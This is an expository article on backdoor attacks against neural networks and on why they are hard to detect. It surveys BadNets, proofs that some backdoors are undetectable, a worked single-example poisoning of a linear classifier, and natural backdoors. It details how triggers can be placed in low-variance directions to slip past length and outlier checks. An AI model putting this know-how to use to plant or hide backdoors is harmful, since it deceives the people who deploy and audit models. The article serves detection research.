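# Detecting backdoors in neural networks, and why detectability is hard to analyse rigorously

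## What a backdoor is and what a detector is asked to decide

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that makes the network give a wrong output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. Researchers have studied backdoors since at least 2017, first in image classifiers and later in language models. They have built detectors that work well against particular attacks, and also proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the attacker and the detector.

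The problem is practical in 2026 because many people run models that others trained. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues noted that the copy of an open model on a user's machine is often a modified version from a public hub such as Hugging Face, rather than the original release.

### The stop-sign example

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural-network classifier computes a score for each label and returns the highest-scoring one. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network's labels mostly match the correct ones in a training set.

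The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find American traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs, using 8,612 images. They then trained a second network on a set that also contained altered images, in which a stop sign had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom and was labelled "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants.

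Clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that a network labels correctly, was 90.0% for the ordinary network and 89.3% for the backdoored one. When the square was present, the backdoored network labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Other triggers worked about as well. With a small picture of a flower in place of the square, clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above that of the ordinary network.

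Language models have no fixed list of labels, but their backdoors have the same structure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, in which a trigger phrase sets off malicious activity. The behaviour stays dormant until the phrase appears, which is why people also call such models "sleeper agents". Most theorems about detectability, however, concern classifiers and other fairly simple networks.

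### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Measuring the accuracy of someone else's model on examples its trainer has never seen does not reveal a backdoor, because accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues assume a user who runs this check and rejects any model below some threshold. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the error rate of their backdoored networks on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the ordinary network, and sometimes it was lower.

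A larger test set helps little. Suppose that one ordinary input in a million happens to carry the trigger. A test set of 10,000 inputs then has about a 99% chance of containing no such input, and if it does contain one, the measured accuracy changes by a hundredth of a percentage point. Testing every possible input is also impossible in practice, because a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take 256^784 forms.

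Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. The company could still have arranged for a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, to always produce an approval, and it can sell that knowledge to applicants. Random spot checks miss behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare among clean data, since otherwise the loss of accuracy would reveal it. Any competent attacker will therefore make sure the classifier is accurate on clean data, so a defender can infer very little from high accuracy.

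### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can put a backdoor into a model through its training data or its weights. In the stop-sign experiment, the attacker adds or alters training examples (called poisoned examples), and ordinary training on them produces the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also allow for an attacker who sets the weights directly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights).

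Altering a model's weights directly requires no retraining. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a demonstration by Zeng and colleagues. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so the models a company trains itself are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not observed any attacker using the technique.

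How a backdoor was inserted determines where a detector can find evidence of it. Poisoned examples leave traces in both the training set and the trained model. If someone changed the weights after training, the training set may contain no evidence. Some attacks, such as the cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, tamper only with the random numbers used in training, leaving the data and the training procedure intact.

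### Dataset, model and input detection

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different tasks, and the defender has different things to work with in each.

In dataset detection, the defender must decide whether a training set contains poisoned examples. The defender has the training set and perhaps a few examples from a trusted source to compare it with. An organisation is in this position when it trains its own model on data it gathered from elsewhere.

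In model detection, the defender must decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor. The defender has the weights, or at least the ability to run the model, and a small sample of clean data, but not the training set. Anyone who downloads a model is in this position. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues gave the first precise statistical formulation of the problem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). They assume that the attacker has no access to the defender's clean sample.

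Input detection takes place while the model is in use. The defender must decide whether a single input carries a trigger. The defender again has the model and a clean sample, but does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues leave out the case of a clean model and a triggered input as unrealistic, since a trigger such as a yellow square has no effect on a model that nobody has tampered with.

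If the attacker changed only the training data, dataset detection is never harder than model detection. A defender who has the training set can train the model and then apply any model detector to it. Model detection can be harder, because training discards most of the information in the data. Pichler and colleagues order four types of detector in this way, by how much information each one has. A clean result on one task does not imply a clean result on the others. For example, a backdoored model may receive only clean inputs for years.

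### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Pichler and colleagues define model detection as guessing the result of a fair coin toss that determines how the training data is drawn. On heads, every training example comes from the clean distribution. On tails, each example has a fixed probability, γ, of coming from the attacker's distribution instead. After training runs as usual, the detector receives the trained model and the clean sample and must guess the result of the toss. The other two tasks follow the same scheme, but the detector receives a different input.

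The detector errs when it flags a clean item (a false positive) or passes a backdoored one (a missed detection). Since the coin is fair, the detector's overall probability of error is the average of the false positive rate and the missed detection rate.

How well any detector can do depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The relevant measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Write P for the distribution of clean items and Q for the distribution of backdoored ones. Then

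TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if no item can come from both. To see the link with error rates, think of a detector as the set A of items that it flags. Q(A) is then the share of backdoored items that it catches, and P(A) is its false positive rate. With equal prior odds the probability that it is right is

½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A)).

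The best detector uses the set A that maximises Q(A) − P(A), and that maximum is TV(P, Q). So on a single draw, the best detector is right with probability 1/2 + TV(P, Q)/2. If the distance is 0.02, this probability is 51%, one percentage point better than guessing at random.

Suppose an attacker poisons 2% of a training set with examples that could never occur in clean data. The distribution of a random example from that set is still only 0.02 from the clean one, because 98% of the examples are clean. A defender who sees one example is right at most 51% of the time. A defender who sees 100 examples from a poisoned set has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, so the best test is right about 93% of the time. Pichler and colleagues show that the distance after N examples is at most γ × N × the distance between a clean example and a poisoned one, where γ is the fraction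 of the set that is poisoned. If the poisoned examples are few and resemble clean ones, even a large training set may not be enough to detect them.

A defender can often improve dataset detection by taking more draws, but this is usually not possible in model detection, where each draw is a whole model and the defender has only one. Running that model on a million inputs gives more information about it, but doesn't provide a second draw from the attacker's distribution of models.

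The formula gives an upper bound on a detector's performance, and reaching it requires knowing both P and Q. Real defenders have only a finite sample from the clean distribution and usually know nothing about the attacker's. Pichler and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem that stems from this lack of knowledge.

Equal prior odds are also a convention, and real odds may be very different. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that flagged 91.4% of models with altered weights at a false positive rate of 9.7%, without access to the original weights. At equal odds, it is right about 91% of the time. In a hub of 1,000 models, 10 of them altered in this way, the same detector would flag about 9 of the altered models and about 96 clean ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Judging a detector for such use requires its false positive rate on clean models, but Pichler and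 colleagues observe that almost all published defences omit this rate and report results only on backdoored models, where a detector that flags everything would score perfectly.

### Access and computing time

A detector with white-box access sees the complete description of a model, including all the weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. In much of the security literature, these terms describe what the attacker can see, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the detector can see, which is the useful sense for studying detectability.

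Undetectability can be statistical or computational. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test does noticeably better than guessing, however long the test runs. This holds when the distributions of clean and backdoored models are close in total variation distance. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove statistical undetectability for a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, even when the detector has access to every weight.

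A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means that the running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues make "noticeably" exact by requiring that, as the problem grows, the test's advantage over guessing eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in the problem's size. The two distributions may still be far apart, so that the ceiling of 1/2 + TV/2 is close to 1, but computing a test that reaches this ceiling would take too long to be practical. Similarly, encrypted text differs from random noise, but no practical test can tell them apart.

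### What a claim of detectability has to fix

The sentence "this backdoor is detectable" has no definite truth value until its author has fixed four things.

1. The clean data. A yellow square on a stop sign is suspicious only because stop signs do not normally have one. In a town that puts yellow inspection stickers on its signs, the same square would be an ordinary feature of the data.

2. The reference distribution, meaning the clean models or clean data with which the detector compares the suspect. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability only relative to a particular honest training algorithm, and a backdoor that blends in among the products of one algorithm may stand out among those of another. A defender who has the original weights has a much easier comparison to make. According to the Microsoft researchers whom Pogorelec cites, reliable detection of altered weights requires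 it.

3. The attacker's freedom. The claim has to specify whether the attacker can poison data, and how much of it, or can change the weights. It also has to specify whether the attacker knows which detector the defender will use. Pichler and colleagues argue that one should assume so, because an attacker can adapt to a published defence while the defender cannot adapt to an attack that nobody has seen yet.

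4. The detector's access and computing time. One of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct escapes every efficient black-box test, although someone who inspects the network's structure may well find it.

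## A worked case of one poisoned example in a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough that one can calculate exactly what a poisoned example does to it, and the calculation shows why the same attack is obvious in one dataset and hard to find in another. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It gives one label if the score is positive and the other if the score is negative. In a simple spam filter, each feature is the number of times a particular word occurs in an e-mail, and a positive score means "not spam".

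One poisoned training example can be enough to create a backdoor in a linear classifier. A theorem from August 2025, since revised, proves this for linear models and, under further conditions, for ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network. The attacker can work from rough bounds on the clean data, without seeing the individual training examples. The theorem doesn't address whether a defender who searches the training set would find the poisoned example.

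### A direction that clean data never use

Suppose the word "quokka" never occurs in clean e-mails. The attacker adds one e-mail containing only this word, labelled "not spam", to the training set. This poisoned example consists of the trigger alone, whereas Gu and colleagues added their yellow square to ordinary pictures of stop signs.

Each e-mail is a vector with one coordinate per word. Let u be the unit vector along the "quokka" coordinate. The poisoned example is r·u, where r is its length. Clean e-mails have no component along u.

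A common way to train a linear classifier, the support vector machine, chooses the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The first term keeps the weights small. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side, and grows as the score falls short of that. The constant C determines how much the loss counts.

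Now write w as v + a·u, where v has no component along u and a is the weight on "quokka". The scores of the clean examples depend only on v, and the score of the poisoned example is a·r. The quantity to minimise therefore splits into two independent parts:

[½‖v‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ v·xᵢ)] + [½a² + C · max(0, 1 − a·r)],

with the sum running over the clean examples. The first bracket is what training would minimise if the poisoned example were absent, so v comes out exactly as it would have on clean data. In the second bracket, increasing a reduces the loss until a·r reaches 1, but it also increases the cost ½a². The minimum lies at

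a = min(C·r, 1/r).

With C = 1 and r = 1, the weight is 1, so each occurrence of "quokka" adds 1 to the score. An e-mail with a score of −2.5 is clearly spam, but it passes the filter if the word occurs three times. Every e-mail without the word keeps its old score, so no test on clean e-mails can reveal the backdoor. Researchers confirmed this by adding a feature that was zero in all the clean examples of several real datasets. On 100 random test inputs, the models trained with and without the poisoned example gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

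In the formula, the weight is greatest at r = 1/√C and decreases for longer examples, so the poisoned example need not be conspicuously long.

### When clean data have a component along the trigger

Suppose instead that clean e-mails sometimes contain the word, so they can counteract the poisoned example during training. Let there be n clean examples, each of length at most R, and let the component of each along u be at most τR in size. The number τ measures how closely a clean example can align with the trigger direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

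One can find a sufficient length for the poisoned example by contradiction. Write xₚ for the poisoned example and suppose that the trained classifier gives it a score below 1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and taking its component along xₚ gives

w·xₚ = C·r² + C · Σ cᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·xₚ),

where cᵢ is 1 if clean example i falls short of a score of 1 on its correct side, 0 if it exceeds that score, and somewhere in between if it lies exactly on the boundary. Each term of the sum is at least −τRr, so the score of the poisoned example is at least C·r² − C·n·τ·R·r. If this is 1 or more, the assumption was false. The attack therefore succeeds whenever

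r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The table shows the result for n = 1,000, R = 10 and C = 1.

| Largest alignment τ | Sufficient length r | Compared with the longest clean example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just above 1 | a tenth |
| 0.0001 | 1.6 | about a sixth |
| 0.001 | 10.1 | about the same |
| 0.05 | 500 | fifty times |

A defender who flags any training example longer than 10 will miss the poisoned example in the first dataset, whose length is just above 1. In the last dataset, an attacker who relies on the formula has to add an example fifty times as long as any clean one, which the same check catches. The two cases differ only in the clean data, since the learning algorithm, the size of the dataset and the attacker's goal are the same.

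A successful attack on the last dataset may not need a length of 500, however. The formula assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which all 1,000 clean examples fall short of their target score, have the largest permitted component along u, and pull in the same direction. In practice many examples exceed their target and contribute nothing, and the others partly cancel out. If the total pull were 5 instead of 500, a length of 5.2 would be enough, and the length check would miss the poisoned example.

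Experiments on real data also needed much shorter examples. Researchers added one poisoned example to each of four public datasets, in the direction in which the data varied least. The example had length 1 in the two regression tasks, which were to predict the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings and the age of abalone from physical measurements. It had length 10 in the two classification tasks, which were to detect spam e-mails and phishing websites.

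Every test input with the trigger received the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.8% on the spam data and from 92.5% to 92.4% on the phishing data. The researchers trained on half of the spam dataset's roughly 4,600 e-mails, and the data's standard deviation in the chosen direction was 0.02. The worst-case formula would therefore require a length of at least 2,300 × 0.02 = 46, more than four times the length that worked. The experiments did not test any detector.

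The small loss of accuracy fits a more general bound. A model's excess error is the distance between its predictions and the best possible ones. When one example in n is poisoned, the excess error on clean inputs is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the excess error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, plus a term that is zero if clean inputs never coincide with the poisoned example. For n = 1,000, the factor is about 1.001. A model that learns the mixture well therefore also does well on clean data, even when the clean examples are not exactly perpendicular to the trigger.

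### What each check needs to know

A length check works only if clean data has bounded length and the defender knows the bound, but genuine e-mails vary enormously in length. Suppose the last dataset in the table also contained a few genuine newsletters of length 600, each still with a component of at most 0.5 along u. The formula would give the same sufficient length of 500, because it depends on the size of that component, not on total length. The poisoned example would then be shorter than the newsletters, so a length check that accepted them would miss it.

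The defender could instead look for unusual directions. If clean data lie in a subspace, the defender can measure the size of each training example's component outside it. In the first dataset of the table, this size is r for the poisoned example and exactly zero for every clean example, so the check catches the poisoned example whatever its length and produces no false positives.

To run this check, the defender has to know the subspace, and an estimate from a small sample can be badly wrong. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates. A sample of 500 trusted images spans at most 500 dimensions, which leaves at least 284 directions in which the sample shows no variation. If most genuine images vary even slightly in those directions, a check that treats any such variation as suspicious will flag them.

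A defender without a trusted sample can instead test whether each training example lies in the span of all the others. The "quokka" e-mail does not, but neither does any genuine e-mail with a word that occurs nowhere else. In a large collection of text, roughly half of the distinct words occur only once, so the test would flag the poisoned example along with many false positives. The defender cannot tell from geometry alone which of the flagged words are triggers, since a trigger can itself be an ordinary feature of the data.

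Most real data fall between these cases, with a little variation in every direction. The defender can divide an example's component in each direction by the standard deviation of clean data in that direction. In the experiments above, the poisoned example in the spam data was 10/0.02 = 500 standard deviations from the average, and the one in the phishing data, where the standard deviation was about 0.17, was nearly 60. If clean data followed a normal distribution, a clean example would almost never be that far out, so the defender could confidently flag the poisoned one.

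But a small standard deviation doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate, which depends on how often clean data take extreme values. Suppose a feature is 2 in one genuine e-mail out of every 10,000 and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is also 0.02, so an e-mail with the value 2 lies about 100 standard deviations from the average. In a training set of a million genuine e-mails, a check with a threshold of 50 standard deviations would flag about 100 of them because of this feature alone. The same problem arises when detectors for deep networks look for outliers in a network's internal representations of the inputs.

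### When a learning problem has room for a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines memorization capacity, which measures how much room a learning problem has for behaviour unrelated to the clean data. The unused direction in the first example is one case of such room.

The setting is a problem with two labels, in which some classifier available to the learner labels every input correctly. Adding the trigger to a clean input must not change its correct label. As in the stop-sign experiment, the attacker adds mislabelled examples that contain the trigger. The learner then picks a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the whole training set, including these examples, a rule known as empirical risk minimisation.

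The memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs such that, for any assignment of labels to the groups, some available classifier gives every group its assigned label and still agrees with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1. If the capacity is zero, the learner cannot freely choose the label of any group of inputs while staying correct on clean data. Manoj and Blum show that this quantity characterises which problems are vulnerable to a backdoor in their setting.

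For linear classifiers the capacity can be large or zero, depending on the data. Suppose that inputs have d coordinates but clean data lie in a subspace of s dimensions. A classifier can then have a positive or negative weight along each of d − s independent directions perpendicular to that subspace, in any combination, without changing any clean prediction. The capacity is therefore at least d − s. For example, a word-count filter with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, trained on e-mails that contain only 4,000 of them, has a capacity of at least 6,000.

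Now suppose that the clean data fill a disc in the plane, and that a straight line through the disc separates the two labels. Any other line mislabels some region of the disc, where clean inputs fall with positive probability. Only the original line labels all the clean data correctly, and it also determines the label of every point outside the disc. The capacity is therefore zero, even though the classifier is still linear.

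Manoj and Blum prove that, when there is an unused direction, the attack succeeds once the number of poisoned examples passes a threshold that does not grow with the size of the clean set, so the poisoned share of the data can be vanishingly small. The threshold is generally higher than one example because their learner may return any classifier with the fewest training errors, and the attacker needs enough examples to rule out those without the backdoor. A single example can be enough for the support vector machine because it also penalises large weights, which leaves only one solution.

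The attacker may not need to know which directions are free. A random direction works with high probability if the number of coordinates is large enough compared with the dimension of the clean data and the gap between the two classes. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, a random direction has on average only a thousandth of its squared length in any given 10-dimensional subspace, so it is almost perpendicular to clean data lying in that subspace. This makes it hard for a defender to list a few suspicious directions in advance.

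The definition of capacity requires the backdoored classifier to agree with the correct one on clean data with probability 1. A capacity of zero therefore doesn't rule out backdoors that cause a few extra errors, which real attackers can accept. If clean data have a standard deviation of 0.02 along u, they may fill the whole space, making the capacity zero. Yet a classifier with a weight of 1 along u typically changes clean scores by only about 0.02, enough to affect only the labels of borderline inputs, while a trigger of length 3 changes the score by 3. The attack on the spam data lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so it would also fail to meet the strict definition.

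### Directions in which clean data vary little

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) analyse such nearly unused directions more quantitatively in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. Their attacker chooses each training example with a fixed probability ρ, shifts the chosen examples by a fixed vector η (the trigger) and gives them the target label. They call the attack successful if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

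The upper bounds on both errors have two parts. One is the learner's ordinary error on the poisoned distribution, which for many methods shrinks as the dataset grows. The other depends on the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The bounds hold if clean inputs become rarer farther from their class average and the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the two class averages along its direction. A trigger perpendicular to the line between the averages always meets the second condition.

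Suppose a trigger has length 4 and the clean data are normally distributed. If the standard deviation along the trigger is 1, a clean input lies more than 1 unit from its class average about 32% of the time, so the bound guarantees little. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same distance is ten standard deviations, and the probability is about 1 in 10²³. For a given trigger length, the attack is therefore most effective in the direction where clean data become rare fastest, which for normally distributed data is the direction of lowest variance. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that an attack must cause errors if the learner fits the poisoned data well and the trigger moves inputs to places where clean data are still common.

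If the clean data lie in a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily small. This is consistent with the support vector machine because the weight there depends on the number of poisoned examples as well as their length. When C = 1, one example of length 0.01 produces a weight of only 0.01. With m identical examples of length r, the weight is min(m·C·r, 1/r), so 10,000 examples of length 0.01 give the trigger the same full effect as one example of length 1. Wang and colleagues fix the poisoned share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset.

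These results are partly encouraging for a defender. A change to an input can be enormous relative to the variation of clean data in the same direction, even though it may be too small for a person to see in an image and a length check would miss it. The attack is effective precisely because it moves inputs to where clean ones are rare, so a defender who knew the clean distribution could usually pick out the triggered examples. The difficulty is learning that distribution well enough, since a small sample describes directions of very low variance worst.

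In nonlinear models, an attack can have a strong effect without leaving a strong trace of this kind. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) analysed kernel ridge regression, an exact model of certain very wide neural networks, and examined how sharply the output curves as the input changes. A cluster of mislabelled poisoned examples produces unusually strong curvature in one direction, and this curvature grows with the square of the attack's effect. But if the poisoned examples are close copies of clean ones, the curvature can vanish while the effect remains strong. A detector that looks only for this curvature then misses the attack, though another kind of test might find it.

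### Detecting and removing poisoned examples

With stronger assumptions, a defender can detect poisoned data without examining the examples one by one. In one result, Manoj and Blum assume that a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a gap of at least γ on each side of the boundary, and that the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The defender looks for a classifier that keeps this gap on the whole training set. If there are enough clean and poisoned examples, no such classifier exists, because it would have to place typical clean inputs at least γ on one side of the boundary and their triggered versions at least γ on the other. The two would then be at least 2γ apart, which is farther than the trigger can move an input. The training loss therefore cannot reach zero, which reveals the contamination.

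The test works only if the defender knows γ and can be sure that clean data would give zero loss. Most real datasets contain some wrong labels or ambiguous examples, so the loss stays above zero even without an attack. To use the test on such data, the defender would have to know how much loss to expect from clean data.

Manoj and Blum obtain a more general result with adversarial training, which looks for a classifier that keeps the correct label under every change in a given set. If the set includes adding the trigger, the poisoned examples conflict with the clean ones, because a clean spam e-mail must be labelled "spam" with or without the trigger, while the poisoned examples label similar triggered e-mails "not spam". Under suitable assumptions, enough poisoned examples keep the loss high, which reveals the poisoning. If the loss is low, the classifier is robust to the backdoor.

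This guarantee requires the defender to know a set of changes that includes the trigger. These changes must not alter an example's correct label, which becomes harder to ensure as the defender enlarges the set to cover more possible triggers. Training must also come close to the lowest achievable loss, since otherwise a high loss may only reflect poor optimisation. Finally, there must be enough poisoned examples. One among 1,000 changes the share of training errors by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a handful of ordinary labelling mistakes would hide. The attack with one "quokka" e-mail can therefore escape a test that would catch an attack with more poisoned e-mails.

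A defender who knows that a dataset is poisoned still has to work out which examples to delete. Manoj and Blum prove that, under similar assumptions, this filtering problem is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that is accurate on new data and immune to the backdoor. A defender who can delete the poisoned examples can train such a classifier on the rest. Conversely, a defender who already has such a classifier can find the poisoned examples by checking where its predictions disagree with the dataset's labels, because it classifies triggered inputs correctly and the poisoned examples are mislabelled.

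The equivalence means that a defence can't avoid the filtering problem by training a robust classifier directly, because any such classifier would also solve the filtering problem. The equivalence doesn't provide an efficient method for either task. The argument also assumes that poisoned examples have wrong labels. Some attacks leave the labels correct, and comparing labels with a robust classifier's predictions would not find those examples.

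## Telling a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data

In the spam filter, the word "quokka" could be an attacker's trigger or just a rare word, and the training data alone did not show which. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that, in general, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. They propose assuming that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature in the data, which makes detection possible again.

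### The argument from features

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns 1 or 0. For images, "contains cat ears" and "contains a yellow square" are both features. In a poisoned training set, the yellow square predicts the label "speed limit", just as cat ears predict the label "cat". Training adjusts the weights to use whatever predicts the labels, so a network learns both features in the same way.

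Statisticians have long studied datasets in which an adversary has replaced a small share of the points. Their methods work because they assume something about the remaining points, for example that values far from the average are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no such formal description exists for natural images, so a defender has no basis for calling a given feature unnatural. They conclude that detection without assumptions is an ill-defined task, which a better algorithm could not solve.

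Their first test case uses hats as the trigger. They pasted generated pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the result tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. Every label in this training set is correct, and a photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible.

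In the second case, nobody changes the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and a small change to a photograph of something else is enough to make an ordinary network answer "tennis ball". The third case, from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, concerns CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Adding antlers to a picture of another animal or object makes networks more likely to answer "deer".

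Some cases are more convincing than others. Pasted hats leave signs of editing that a detector might find, although Khaddaj and colleagues expect more careful editing or an image generator to remove them. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) avoids this problem by choosing triggers from the ordinary objects already present in a public photograph collection. Networks trained this way responded reliably to the triggers and lost only a little accuracy on clean images.

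A photograph of a dog with a tennis ball has two defensible labels, so the network is clearly wrong only if the change is so small that any person would still call the picture a dog.

The argument shows only that some triggers are indistinguishable from natural features, so a detector that makes no assumptions must sometimes fail. Many triggers, such as the yellow square, look odd to anyone who knows what stop signs normally look like, although that knowledge is itself an assumption about the clean data.

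### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a pattern that works like a trigger in a normally trained model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) require that a model with any backdoor, planted or natural, be accurate on clean inputs and wrong on triggered ones. They also require that the same trigger work on most inputs, and that a person still see the original class after the trigger is added. The last condition excludes a large, clearly visible tennis ball as a trigger.

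Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused one image classifier to assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs to a single wrong class. The word "tomatoes" changed how a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative labelled 90% of test reviews. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315.

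They attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. But they found the triggers by searching for patterns that fool a trained model, which does not show that those patterns occur in its training data. Two other studies started from patterns that do occur in the training data.

Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and researchers already knew that networks associate these with the class "carton". Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random watermarks to 998 photographs and measured how the class scores of 20 standard networks responded. Scores for classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also reacted to Chinese characters. In one network, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them. A score can react without changing the final label, so the characters may not work as a trigger for all 285 classes.

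Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a natural backdoor while testing a detector for planted ones. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They ran their detector on CC3M, a public dataset of about three million captioned images, without poisoning it. The most suspicious items included pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. The dataset contained 798 of them, about 0.03% of the total.

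Huang and colleagues then searched for a trigger in two trained models and recovered a cake-like pattern from both. When pasted onto ImageNet photographs, the pattern produced the expected wrong answer 92.4% of the time in their own model and 98.9% in a public model that others had trained on a related, larger dataset. The success rate alone would not prove that the repeated pictures were the cause, since clean models often have some pattern that fools them, but the pattern's resemblance to a cake makes that explanation much more likely.

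Language models for code also have natural backdoors, which *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) attributes to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a simple cue that happens to predict the answer in clean but biased data. These models rely on conspicuous words in the code instead of working out what the program does.

### Who put the feature there

One can object that a backdoor is something an attacker has planted, so the hats are a backdoor and the birthday cakes are an accident, even if the two look alike.

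A trigger is different from an ordinary feature, but the difference may not show up in the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes 500 photographs of cats in hats. They might come from readers of a knitting magazine, or from an attacker who chose exactly the same photographs. The files are identical in both cases, so any algorithm that reads only the files gives the same answer in both, and must be wrong in one of them.

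The data can still make an attack seem more or less likely. Identical squares on mislabelled stop signs, for example, are far more likely to come from an attacker than from chance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a feature that is linked to the label because someone has distorted how the data were sampled, so the link is absent from the true distribution. A defender who could draw fresh, trusted examples could therefore check whether hats really predict cats. This check would expose the attacker's hats, but it would also flag the knitting magazine's photographs, because the magazine's readers are not a representative sample of cat owners either.

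Provenance records, which list where each file came from and who has changed it, give more direct evidence of intent. They can show that all 500 photographs arrived from one new account on the same day, but not whether a model trained on the photographs has a weakness that someone could exploit. Even if the birthday cakes have an innocent origin, an attacker could still use them. Records are also often incomplete. Curators of large web datasets typically keep only a list of links, as Huang and colleagues note, and the image behind a link can change after the list is made.

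Defenders can also combine data analysis with provenance. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations, and suggests borrowing methods that look for features whose link with the label is stable across environments. If a defender treats each contributor as an environment, a hat that predicts "cat" in only one contributor's files would stand out. This requires reliable records of who contributed what, and an attacker with many accounts could defeat it.

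### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a defender has to assume something, and choose an assumption tied to the attack's success. A trigger is useful to an attacker because it changes the model's output, so they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to pick out the planted one first.

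Here, the support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it, so a trigger's support is the set of poisoned examples. The output of interest is the margin, which is the model's score for the label attached to an example minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the model predicts the attached label. For a mislabelled poisoned example, a positive margin means the backdoor works.

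Now suppose that many models are each trained on a random part of the training set. For a given feature, the output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature, taken over models whose training data contained exactly k other examples with it. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the average gain from one more such example. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed. One more photograph of the breed helps a model noticeably with other photographs of it, while one more photograph with grass in it changes very little.

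One experiment tested the definition on CIFAR-10 by adding a small red square to 1% of the training images and giving these images a single label. Across 100,000 models, the margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of poisoned examples in the training data, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

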